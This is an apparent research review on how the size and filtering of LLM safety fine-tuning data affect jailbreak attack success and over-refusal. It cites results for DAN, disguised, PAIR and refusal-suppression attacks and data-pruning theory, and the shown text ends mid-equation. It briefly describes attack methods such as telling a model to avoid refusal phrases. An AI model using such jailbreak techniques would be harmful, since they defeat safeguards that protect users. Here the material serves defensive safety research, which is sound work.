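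The fall in disguised ASR from 9.5% to 2.3% matters more than its size suggests because an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% at the higher rate and 21% at the lower one. Real attempts are not fully independent, but the lower rate still makes repeated attempts much less likely to succeed.

The team reports that reaching more than 95% satisfactory responses required up to 60,000 safety examples. This measure averages the share of harmful prompts that the model handles safely and the share of harmless prompts that it answers. But on WildJailbreak's own disguised prompts, the average was already 90.9% with 2,000 examples and passed 95% with 10,000, so 60,000 is better read as the largest amount in this series than as a minimum. In a second series, with 300,000 general examples, the attack success rate on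 disguised prompts fell from 4.3% with 20,000 safety examples to 1.7% with 200,000. The gains were small by then but had not stopped, and scores for general ability barely changed.

The extra training steps from a larger set matter less here than in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, because general data made up most of every mixture. Going from 2,000 to 60,000 safety examples raised the number of updates by about 38%, from 9,500 to 13,125. The model trained on 60,000 direct examples had as many updates as the one trained on all four parts, yet it gave harmful answers to 57.0% of the disguised prompts. Two thousand mixed examples did far better with a thirtieth of the safety data. This supports the view that a set needs disguised examples, and it shows that a larger set does not make up for leaving them out.

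### Harmful and harmless examples

The team also trained models on parts of a larger sample, with 50,000 examples from each of the four groups.

| Parts included | Direct ASR | DAN ASR | Disguised ASR | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
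| Harmful, direct and disguised | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Disguised and harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

Direct and disguised examples had different effects in training. The model trained only on disguised harmful requests still complied with a fifth of the direct ones, as if it had learned to detect harm in elaborate role-plays but not in plain requests.

Models trained without harmless examples refused more than half of the harmless disguised prompts, as expected. More surprisingly, they were also easier to attack. The model trained only on disguised harmful requests had an attack success rate of 44.3% on DAN, and adding their harmless counterparts reduced it to 16.0%. The larger training set may explain some of this drop. However, the model trained on both kinds of harmful request had a rate of 36.7%, apparently with the same amount of safety data as the 16.0% model, so the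 mixture must matter too.

A likely explanation is that a model can fit a set of disguised harmful requests by refusing everything written in that style. This shortcut works on WildJailbreak's test prompts but fails on DAN templates, which are written differently. Once the training data includes harmless requests in the same style, the model has to use the content of a request to fit the data. A filter that keeps only examples about harm would discard these harmless requests and could make the model less safe as well as less helpful.

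### Noisy refusals in the Tulu 2 data

The general data in these experiments came from the training mix for Tulu 2, an open chat model. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports that some responses in this mix refused a harmful request and then complied with it. To avoid teaching this habit, the researchers deleted every example that contained a typical refusal phrase.

The noisy refusals in the original mix provided much of the model's protection. Removing them raised the direct attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 20.8% to 59.1% and the share of toxic outputs on another test from 3.3% to 65.9%. Over-refusal on XSTest fell only slightly, from 9.6% to 8.4%.

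This is good evidence against crude filtering, but weaker evidence for keeping contradictory responses. The deletion removed sound refusals along with the contradictory ones, and the team did not train a model with only the contradictory ones removed. Replacing the deleted data with 200,000 WildJailbreak examples lowered the attack success rate to 3.1%, well below the rate from either keeping the original noisy mix or deleting the weak data without replacing it.

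The team also added older public safety data to the mix without refusals. They used HH, Safe-RLHF (from the same Peking University project as PKU-SafeRLHF) and a collection of DAN jailbreak prompts. For HH and Safe-RLHF, they trained on the preferred response in each pair. Direct ASR on HarmBench rose from 59.1% to 66.0%, but DAN ASR fell from 66.0% to 27.3%. These results could be read as showing that noisy data is harmful for direct requests but useful against disguised ones.

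Separate runs with each dataset rule this out.

| Added to the mix without refusals | Direct ASR | DAN ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 66.0 |
| HH | 45.3 | 68.0 |
| Safe-RLHF | 77.4 | 69.3 |
| HH and Safe-RLHF | 69.2 | 71.0 |
| DAN prompts | 53.5 | 27.3 |
| All three | 66.0 | 27.3 |

All of the improvement on the DAN test came from the DAN prompts, and none from the preference sets. Safe-RLHF made the model considerably worse on direct requests. The team suspects that the better response in a pair can still be a bad one to imitate, as Kumar and colleagues found with PKU-SafeRLHF. The long-tail argument justifies tolerating an odd prompt or a clumsy refusal, but not a response that helps the attacker, because adding more of those will only teach the model to comply.

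### Unseen topics and disguises

WildJailbreak's training and test prompts share a style, so a fall in ASR may partly reflect familiarity with that style. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. Its dataset, Egida, combines 2,949 harmful requests with about 20 attack styles, giving 61,830 prompts. The training and test sets share no topics or attack styles, though one test style belongs to the same family as two of the training styles.

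Researchers used DPO to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion. Each preference pair contrasted an unsafe answer from the model being trained with a safe answer from another model. Models that gave fewer unsafe answers therefore had fewer pairs, and the sets ranged from 2,153 to 6,410 pairs.

Attack success fell by 10% to 30%, and most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, but the smaller Qwen model kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The smaller Llama needed only 1,000 pairs to become safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The point at which more data stops helping evidently depends on the model, so a figure from one model is a poor guide to another.

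The curves for individual topics stayed fairly close together as the training set grew, while those for attack styles were much further apart. This fits the idea that attack styles are harder to cover than topics. The most effective styles also differed between models, even within the same family. A developer who removes examples because one model already handles them may therefore remove examples that would help another model.

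Another experiment by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues fits poorly with the long-tail argument. They varied the number of topics from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to twelve. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. If coverage were the main reason to keep a large set, variety should have mattered more than volume. The larger sets may have helped because they gave the models more training. The smaller models used batches of 8 pairs, so one pass through 2,000 pairs takes 250 updates and one through 6,000 takes 750, at a very low learning rate. If so, more passes through a small set might have had a similar effect.

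Other recent work finds that variety does matter. Wu and colleagues built a set of 18,773 disguised requests that varied in wording, type of harm and disguise. A Llama model trained on it had an attack success rate of 2% on HarmBench, compared with 9% for one trained on WildJailbreak. But a model trained on ATTAQ, which had the least even spread of harms among the sets they compared, reached 1%. The new set also included carefully structured responses from GPT-4o-mini, which could account for some of its advantage. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial training, in which developers provoke failures in a model and then correct them, leaves the model open to other attacks if it always provokes similar harmful behaviour.

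More data also raised over-refusal in some of the Egida models. The larger Llama began to refuse many more harmless requests after about 2,000 pairs and refused more than 20% of them at nearly 4,000. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues added outside data to reach 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama refused up to 35% of the prompts in one test of borderline requests and 70% in a harder one. The larger Qwen remained stable even at 100,000. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing ordinary preference data into the safety set, because every such mixture made the models less safe. This is consistent with the WildJailbreak result, where the harmless examples closely imitated harmful ones and taught the model to tell the two apart.

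### More data or better-chosen data

A developer who prefers a filtered set can accept almost all of this evidence. In the Llama 2, WildJailbreak and Egida experiments, the researchers mostly enlarged a set by adding data from the same source, and the results show that more examples usually beat fewer of the same quality. None of the three projects compared a large set with a carefully chosen part of it, so the results don't show whether an unfiltered set beats a filtered one.

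The large sets were also filtered. The WildJailbreak team discarded disguised prompts that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. Wu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and prompts that a classifier judged safe. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues reviewed their requests by hand, removed duplicates and trained only on prompts that the model had answered unsafely. All three teams checked that examples were valid, then kept as many valid ones as they could. This is easier to defend than keeping everything, and it narrows the disagreement to whether to discard valid examples that seem redundant or too easy.

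Recent studies suggest that many safety examples are redundant. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports that, on Wu and colleagues' own data, the share of unsafe responses levelled off at around 1% after 1,000 examples. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), using a quarter to a half of the available attack examples worked about as well as using all of them in most settings, although results fluctuated for some stronger attacks.

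In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 80,426 examples, mostly from WildJailbreak prompts, that teach a model to summarise the answer it would give, check the summary against a safety policy and only then reply. Training on a random 500 of these gave results comparable to training on the full set. This is evidence against the need for volume, but because the 500 were random, it does not support selecting examples. The result also depended on making 15 passes through the small sets and only two through the full one. To save time, they compared the set sizes on direct requests and three non-adaptive attacks. They left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises a prompt after seeing the model's response, although a small set seems most likely to fall short against these.

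Cao and colleagues also tested a Llama model fine-tuned on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples. It almost never answered a direct harmful request, and training had cut the success rate of GPTFuzzer, an attack that starts from a stock of templates, from 86% to 6%. But the success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, fell only from 74% to 67%. A model trained on their own 80,426 examples reduced it to 30%. Part of that advantage came from the response format, since a version trained on 63,000 examples, with prompts from WildJailbreak alone, also beat the 262,000-example model on several attacks. Adding three more families of disguise then improved results on two attacks that were not in the training data, though it also made the set larger. Varied disguises probably help a model resist new ones, but 262,000 examples with ordinary responses gave little protection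 against an attacker who could keep adjusting the request.

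## What data-pruning theory predicts

Safety researchers have seldom compared training on a whole pool of examples with training on a carefully chosen part of it, but theorists have done so for much simpler models, whose error they can calculate exactly. In the procedure they call data pruning, they score every example, discard some and train on the rest. In their models, the best choice of what to keep depends on how much data there is, how accurate its labels are and how well the scores rank the examples.

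### Power laws and redundant data

In many areas of machine learning, error falls as a power of the number of training examples:

$$L(P) = A\,P^{-\nu}$$

In the power law $L = A P^{-\nu}$, $P$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the loss (a measure of error on new data), $A$ is a constant, and the exponent $\nu$ sets how quickly the loss falls. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites an exponent of 0.095 for a large language model in pretraining. At that exponent, ten times as much data multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.095}$, or about 0.80, so a loss of 3.4 falls to about 2.7. Halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times as much data.

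Exponents vary widely. In machine translation they run from 0.35 to 0.48, so ten times the data cuts the loss to between a third and just under half of its original value. As the number of safety examples rose from 2,000 to 60,000, attack success on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts fell at a rate equivalent to an exponent of about 0.4, although the data points are too few and noisy to establish that it follows a power law.

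Sorscher and colleagues interpret a small exponent as a sign of redundancy. If ten times the data helps so little, most of the added examples probably repeat what the model has already learned, and a filter that selects the informative ones might give the same benefit with far fewer examples.

### Easy and hard examples in a linear model

To test the idea mathematically, they used about the simplest learner there is. Each example is a list of $N$ random numbers, $x$. A "teacher", which is a fixed list of weights $T$, labels the example $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $T \cdot x$. A "student" sees $P$ labelled examples and tries to recover the teacher's rule. The pruning has four steps:

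1. Train a probe student briefly on all the data, which gives rough weights $J$.
2. Compute each example's margin, $m = J \cdot (y\,x)$, where $y$ is its label.
3. Keep the fraction $f$ of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student on those examples alone.

The margin measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the probe's decision boundary, so the smaller the margin, the harder the example. If the task were to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, a request for help with a murder and a request for a cake recipe would both have large margins, and a question about killing weeds would have a small one.

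The mathematics gives two predictions. First, which examples are better to keep depends on how large $P$ is compared with $N$. With little data, easy examples show the student roughly where the boundary lies, and keeping only hard ones is worse than choosing at random. With plenty of data, the student can find the rough position anyway, and hard examples fix its exact position.

Second, error can fall faster than a power law, but only if the filter becomes stricter as the pool grows. If a developer always keeps the hardest 20%, the error falls rapidly at first, then only in proportion to $1/P$, as it does with random data. If the retained fraction keeps shrinking, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Halving the error under a $1/P$ law requires doubling the data, whereas under an exponential law in which 1,000 more examples halve the error, 10,000 more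 divide it by about 1,000.

Sorscher and colleagues then looked for the same effects in image recognition. When they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best examples to keep switched from easy to hard as the data grew, as predicted. On CIFAR-10 and two other image sets, error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger pools more strictly. In the experiment closest to safety training, they fine-tuned a model pretrained on a much larger image collection. Fine-tuning on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 matched or beat fine-tuning on all of it, which is consistent with the argument that a pretrained model needs few examples.

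The gains were smaller on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the scores did poorly, and with the best one the researchers could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Every score also increased the imbalance in class sizes, which reduced accuracy until the researchers restored some balance by hand.

### What an inaccurate score costs

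These predictions assume that the probe ranks examples correctly. Sorscher and colleagues also analyzed the case where the probe's weights point in a slightly different direction from the teacher's. The filter then keeps examples that are near the probe's boundary but may be far from the teacher's, so the student may learn little from them.

If the scorer is a linear classifier 10 degrees away from the correct one, the two disagree on 10/180 of inputs, or 5.6%, and keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, they disagree on 11.1% of inputs and the limit is 46%. Even with a scorer that is right about 94% of the time, then, only about three quarters of the pool can usefully be discarded.

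Safety filters are often much stricter. STAR-1's scoring step kept about 6% of its candidates, but the limit does not apply to it directly because it scored the quality of responses rather than their distance from a boundary. Stricter filters probably still need more accurate scores, because they keep only the extreme end of the ranking, where a few badly scored examples can make up much of what remains.

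### When a random sample beats a filter

Score-based filtering has a more general problem, even when the scores are accurate. Experiments have repeatedly found that most score-based filters do worse than a random sample of the same size when they keep about 30% of the data or less. Ayed and Hayou (2023) set out to explain this finding in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*.

In their explanation, a filter that keeps the best-scoring 20% of a growing pool settles on a fixed cutoff score and discards every example on the wrong side of it. Collecting another million examples does not help, because the filter rejects the same regions again. The filtered data gives the model no guidance about those regions, so the model may do anything there. A random sample thins every region equally and removes none of them completely.

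Ayed and Hayou prove that this can permanently harm the model. Their proof covers two-class problems with a large enough neural network and a score that uses the label. If the filter keeps less than some fraction of the data, the model stays worse than one trained on a random sample, even with unlimited data. The proof does not give that fraction. The 30% figure comes from experiments, including their own on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, where three published scores mostly did worse than random selection below that level.

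One of Ayed and Hayou's simulations shows how badly a reasonable score can fail. The labels were partly random, so an example far from the class boundary occasionally had the other class's label. The score favoured examples that produced a large error, a common measure of difficulty. When the filter kept 20% of the examples, most of those left on each side of the boundary had the other side's label. The simulation computed the scores from the true labelling rule, so a more accurate scorer would not have prevented this.

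This result is compatible with the optimistic one from Sorscher and colleagues. On clean data with a linear boundary, the same kind of score beat the power law once there was enough data. It did poorly at strict settings when the boundary was curved or the labels were noisy. Safety data surely has both a curved boundary and noisy labels.

Ayed and Hayou's proposed fix is to fill part of the training set with randomly chosen rejected examples and give them extra weight. Suppose a developer wants to keep 6,000 of 60,000 examples. The filter chooses the top 5,400, and the other 600 come at random from the 54,600 it rejected. Each of the 600 counts 91 times in the loss because it stands in for 91 rejected examples. On average, the weighted set gives the same loss as the full pool.

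In the simulation with partly random labels, the repaired filter needed a third to half as much data as random selection at moderate settings, but random selection still did better when only 10% of the data was kept. On images, the repaired filters sometimes beat random selection, though not always by a significant margin, and the best split between scored and random examples was hard to find. The large weights also pose a risk for safety data, since one bad response among the 600 would also count 91 times.

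### The quality of the labels

In the model that Sorscher and colleagues analysed, the teacher's labels are always right. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, allow them to be systematically wrong. Their theory involves three sets of weights: $w_*$ gives the true labels, $w_g$ belongs to the "generator" that labelled the training data, and $w_o$ belongs to the "pruner" that scores the examples. Three cosines describe how they relate:

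$$\rho = \cos\angle(w_g, w_*), \qquad \rho_* = \cos\angle(w_o, w_*), \qquad \rho_g = \cos\angle(w_o, w_g)$$

Generator quality is $\rho$, pruner quality is $\rho_*$, and $\rho_g$ measures how closely the pruner agrees with the generator, where 1 means perfect agreement. The generator's error rate is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, so a generator with $\rho = 0.95$ mislabels about 10% of examples.

The pruner sees $t = x \cdot w_o$ and keeps an example when $q(t) = 1$. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the fraction to be kept and ask which choice of examples gives the lowest error when data is very abundant:

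$$\rho \to 1,\ \rho_* \to 1:\quad q(t) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,|t| \le c\,\big]$$

$$\rho < 1,\ \rho_* \to 1:\quad q(t) = \mathbf{1}\big[\,|t| \ge c\,\big]$$

If the labels and the scores are both excellent, it is best to keep the hardest examples, those within a distance $c$ of the boundary. If the scores are excellent but the labels are flawed, it is best to keep the easiest, because two slightly different boundaries disagree mainly about examples near them. Easy examples are far from both boundaries, so their labels are usually right.

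Both results concern which examples to keep once a developer has decided how many. Dohmatob and colleagues used simulations to examine whether to discard any at all. They compared keeping hard examples with keeping a random sample of the same size, for small and large pools and for strong and weak generators. The table shows which approach gave the lowest error.

| | Strong generator | Weak generator |
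|---|---|---|
| Little data | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Abundant data | Keep a small, hard subset | Keep everything |

Pruning gave better results than keeping all the data in only one of the four cases. The paper's conclusion that more data is better in the other three is too broad, because its experiments used only one pruning method. Under its own theorem, keeping easy examples is the better choice when the generator is weak, so a filter that kept hard ones was bound to do poorly. The reported settings for the strong generator are also geometrically impossible, because they make the generator and the pruner both perfect but put the agreement between them at only 0.5. The table is therefore more reliable for the direction of the effects than for their size.

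### How much to keep

In later work, Dohmatob (2026), *Hard Way, The Only Way*, gives a more exact answer for the ideal case, where labels and scores are perfect. When examples far outnumber input dimensions, the number to keep is about $2N$, however large the pool is. Keeping fewer leaves parts of the rule undetermined, and any examples beyond that number are mostly redundant.

With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the formulas give an error of about 2.4% for training on everything and 0.23% for training on the best 2,000. Training on the hardest 2,000 does nearly as well, at about 0.27%. The best 2,000 exclude examples very close to the boundary.

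Some of the tenfold reduction in error from discarding 98% of the data comes from the choice of loss. The student here minimises squared error, and Dohmatob notes that slow improvement with full data is typical of such losses. The student that Sorscher and colleagues studied already improved at the faster $1/P$ rate without pruning. Language models normally train on a logarithmic loss, so they may have less to gain from pruning.

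When examples are scarce, the best policy is to keep the easiest 54% if the scores are perfect and to keep everything if they are uninformative, but the choice barely changes the error. With 100 dimensions per example, the best filter gives an error of about 47.1%, compared with about 47.5% for using all the data and 50% for guessing.

The preference for hard examples also depends on the shape of the data. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) analyses two classes that form separate clouds of points. In this setting, keeping only examples with large margins can beat using the full set, because those examples best show where each cloud's centre is.

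### One thousand mathematics problems or one million

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain a puzzle about training models to solve mathematics problems. From other papers, they collected the percentage scores below on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. Every model started from the same 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

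| Training examples | All AIME 2024 questions | Hardest AIME questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000, curated | 56.7 | – |
| 1,000, from another collection | – | 28.4 |
| 2,000 | – | 35.4 |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1 |
| 59,000 | 53.3 | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| 1 million | – | 64.9 |

On the full exam, 1,000 curated examples beat both 59,000 and 114,000, but accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues treat the base model as the generator. They argue that a small set of hard examples is enough to refine the model on typical questions, where it is strong, but that it needs a large volume of data for the hardest questions, where it is weak.

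The evidence for this explanation is weak. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the model trained on 1,000 examples beat the one trained on 59,000 by a single question, with 17 correct answers (56.7%) against 16 (53.3%). The higher score also comes from s1, a project about giving models more time to reason when they are tested, so the data may not fully explain it.

The 1,000 examples in the hardest-questions column came from a different collection from the curated 1,000 in the other column, so the hardest-questions column shows the effect of size, not filtering. Even in that column, 10,000 examples beat 114,000. The base model is also an odd choice of generator, because the generator in the theory writes the labels, and Dohmatob and colleagues themselves say that the worked solutions in such datasets come from a larger model. The figures show that a test of average performance can favour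 a small set while a test of the hardest cases favours a large one, but they don't show that the theory explains why.

### From linear classifiers to safety data

Safety training has produced a similar pattern. A few thousand examples are nearly enough for direct requests, while resistance to disguised ones keeps improving up to tens of thousands. The theory applies here only by analogy, because its theorems concern linear classifiers that sort random numbers into two classes. Treating direct prompts as the average case and adversarial prompts as the hard case would suggest that a developer can filter for the first but needs volume for the second. But a language model writes text, and nobody knows what its equivalent of $N$ would be, so a developer can't use the formulas to determine whether 60,000 safety examples count as abundant.

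A developer can, however, test whether the pool is redundant for a given type of prompt by training on random subsets of increasing size and measuring the attack success rate. If the rate levels off before the whole pool is used, that suggests redundancy. If it is still falling at that point, discarding examples will probably raise it unless the filter is good.

The theorems also concern average error on inputs drawn from the same source as the original pool, whereas attackers look for the rare requests that a model handles badly. Ayed and Hayou's result about rejected regions is therefore more relevant to safety than the formulas for ideal pruning, and its proof also covers neural networks.

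The theory's results on label quality probably apply to safety data too. Suppose a company inherits a safety set labelled under an older, stricter policy. Both policies prohibit help with bomb-making and allow birthday cards, but only the older one prohibits lock-picking lessons. The hard examples are then the most likely to have labels the company no longer wants, and a filter that selects for difficulty will keep them. Under the theory, the company should keep easy examples instead. It could also relabel the hard ones and train on them, an option the theorems leave out.

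### Repeated passes over a small set

Pruning theory mostly assumes that a model trains until it has learned all it can from the data. If the number of updates is fixed instead, the model has to train on a small filtered set repeatedly, and whether filtering helps depends on how quickly repeated examples lose their value.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) compared filtered and unfiltered data for training models to match images to captions. Their pool had 128 million pairs, and a widely used filter kept about 10% of them. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the first model had seen each of its pairs about 32 times, and the second had seen each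 of its pairs three or four times.

They describe the decline with a half-life, as for a radioactive substance. Error falls in proportion to $n^{b}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows, where $b$ is negative and a larger negative value means more useful data. For an example the model has already seen $k$ times,

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of repeats after which $b$ has halved. The best tenth of their data started at $b = -0.18$ and the fourth-best tenth at $-0.10$. If the half-life were four repeats, the best tenth would be at $-0.09$ after four of them, and fresh data from the worse group would teach the model more. The crossover they measured came at about that point. As a result, the best filter depended on the length of training: the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30%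 beyond that.

Text seems to follow the same pattern, though researchers disagree about how much repetition is too much. Earlier work found that a language model can make about four passes over its pretraining data before the returns diminish significantly. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) made more passes useful by adjusting weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small and discourages memorisation. With this adjustment, ten passes over a strictly filtered tenth of a web collection beat one pass over the whole. Repeated data still did worse than fresh filtered data. For their largest model, at the same total amount of training, ten passes scored 0.489 on a benchmark, or 0.523 with doubled weight decay, compared with 0.550 for fresh filtered data.

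Stricter filters leave less text, so repetition starts to harm the model sooner. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compares the top 1% of a collection by quality with the next 9%, a larger set of slightly worse text. After 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the model that kept repeating the top 1% had a loss of 2.80, against 2.33 for the model trained on the next 9%. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), even a 2% to 4% rise in loss from repetition is equivalent to wasting 19% to 33% of the computing budget, because loss falls very slowly as computing increases (a power law with a small exponent).

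These results all come from pretraining or image models, and fine-tuning may be different. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) provide the most striking evidence of a difference in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions with long chains of thought, using 51,200 updates in every run. Training on 400 examples 128 times each gave accuracy 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the test, than training on 51,200 examples once each. Accuracy kept rising until the model had memorised its training examples almost perfectly.

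Repetition helped partly by teaching the model to finish its answers before reaching the length limit, since unfinished answers score zero. After a single pass over the large set, the model finished only 24% of its answers, compared with 89% for models trained for 32 passes. But a 4-billion-parameter model's average score peaked at 29.1% after 8 passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), who work for Baseten, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using four datasets from the company's customers. After about two passes through the data, the quality of the models' answers stopped improving and the models got worse at following general instructions. Tripling the number of fresh examples reduced the loss in every experiment, but it did not let the models train for more passes before these problems appeared.

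The difference may come from what the models had to learn. Long reasoning has a format that takes many updates to learn, but a few hundred examples are enough to show it. A customer's task may involve more varied content, so each new example adds something. Safety training involves both a format and varied content. Repetition may teach the format of a refusal well, as Cao and colleagues' 15 passes over 500 safety examples suggest, but recognising a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise depends more on content. Extra passes can't replace examples of a disguise that the filter removed, so a developer who plans to repeat a filtered set should measure direct and adversarial attack success separately as the number of passes grows.

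## Whether the discarded examples harm training or only add little

If weak safety examples only repeat what the model has already learned, discarding them saves computing time and leaves the model about as safe as before. But if the examples teach it something wrong, keeping them for scale makes the model give more harmful answers.

A developer can test whether the discarded examples harm training or only add little by adding them back to the filtered set and training again. The attack success rate should stay level if the examples are redundant and rise if they mislead the model. The data-scaling experiment by Guan and colleagues comes close to this test, because their larger set contains the smaller one.

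### 63,094 original pairs and 5,406 filtered ones

Guan and colleagues trained their small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on samples of increasing size from the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and from the filtered pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They tested each version with refusal suppression, an attack that tells the model not to use the usual refusal phrases. The attack worked on 34.9% of the prompts before DPO. The table gives the success rate after DPO, in percent.

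| Pairs used | Original pairs | Filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| 200 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| 500 | 33.3 | 28.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 24.0 |
| 2,000 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 19.8 | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3 | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2 | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9 | – |

More data helped within each series, but at every size the filtered pairs did better than the same number of originals. At about 5,000 pairs, where the two models also had nearly the same number of updates, the rates were 25.0% and 0.3%. This is close to the size-matched comparison that STAR-1 lacked.

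Comparing the two complete sets tests more directly whether the discarded pairs do harm. One model was trained on only the 5,406 pairs that the filter kept. The other was trained on all 63,094 pairs, which included the kept pairs just as often and 57,688 discarded ones. On the 313 test prompts, the first model gave one harmful answer and the second gave about 31. Merely redundant pairs should not have made the model less safe, so some of the discarded pairs probably undid part of what it learned from the kept ones.

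In these results, 1,000 filtered pairs do about as well as 5,000 originals (24.0% against 25.0%), so each filtered pair is worth about five originals. But 2,000 filtered pairs do about as well as 40,000 originals (12.8% against 12.2%), which makes each worth about 20. The filter needs 11.7 originals to produce one filtered pair, so a developer with a fixed pool loses by filtering if each filtered pair is worth five originals and gains if it is worth 20.

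The next table applies this to pools of different sizes, assuming the filter always keeps one pair in 11.7. Figures marked "about" are estimates between measured points.

| Original pairs in the pool | ASR after training on all | Pairs left by the filter | ASR after training on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25.0% | 430 | about 30% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | 860 | about 25% |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | 1,710 | about 15% |
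| 40,000 | 12.2% | 3,430 | about 6% |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | 5,406 | 0.3% |

On these estimates, keeping everything is better below about 20,000 pairs and filtering is better above it. Keeping everything may help in a small pool only because the model trains for longer. At 256 pairs per batch, two passes through 430 pairs take about four updates, too few to change a model much, while two passes through 5,000 take about 40. A developer with a small pool could make more passes through the filtered pairs instead, but Guan and colleagues kept the number of passes fixed. In the large pools, the original data also had the advantage of more updates but still did worse.

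The exchange rates are rough because they come from one small model and one attack, and a rate near 25% on 313 prompts has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The difference between one harmful answer and 31 is still much too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Guan and colleagues repeated their runs with different random seeds only at 100 and 200 pairs. Those results varied little, but DPO had barely changed the model at those sizes, so they are weak evidence of how much the larger runs would vary.

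The filtered pairs also made this model refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 47.6% to 69.2% of the 250 harmless prompts. Without a matching figure for the model trained on all the original pairs, it is unclear how much of the filtered model's safety came from refusing more requests of every kind.

The results are more reassuring for the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where filtering improved safety without increasing over-refusal. After training on all the original pairs, the attack success rate was 12.5% under refusal suppression and 2.9% under a role-play attack called AIM. Training on the 5,406 filtered pairs reduced both to zero. Over-refusal was 10.8% before DPO, 9.2% with the original pairs and 8.8% with the filtered ones.

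### How two refusals can teach a model to comply

Most of the pairs that this filter discards have two safe responses or two unsafe ones. Pairs of unsafe responses could do damage because DPO raises the probability of one relative to the other. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that pairs of refusals can also do damage, by making a model comply with requests it used to refuse.

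The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$. Training can increase this difference while lowering both scores. If the preferred response's score falls from 0 to −3 and the rejected one's from 0 to −5, the difference rises from 0 to 2 and the loss decreases. But the preferred response now has only $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of its former probability, and the lost probability has moved to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement.

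In an experiment with one-word answers, training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes". The proposed explanation is that "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so pushing down one also pushes down the other. Subtracting one representation from the other removes much of their shared meaning, and the remaining direction can favour an unrelated or opposite word.

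The same thing happened in safety training. To train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses per prompt. They marked a refusal as better than compliance and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set.

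To find the pairs responsible, they scored how similar the model's representations of the two responses were:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

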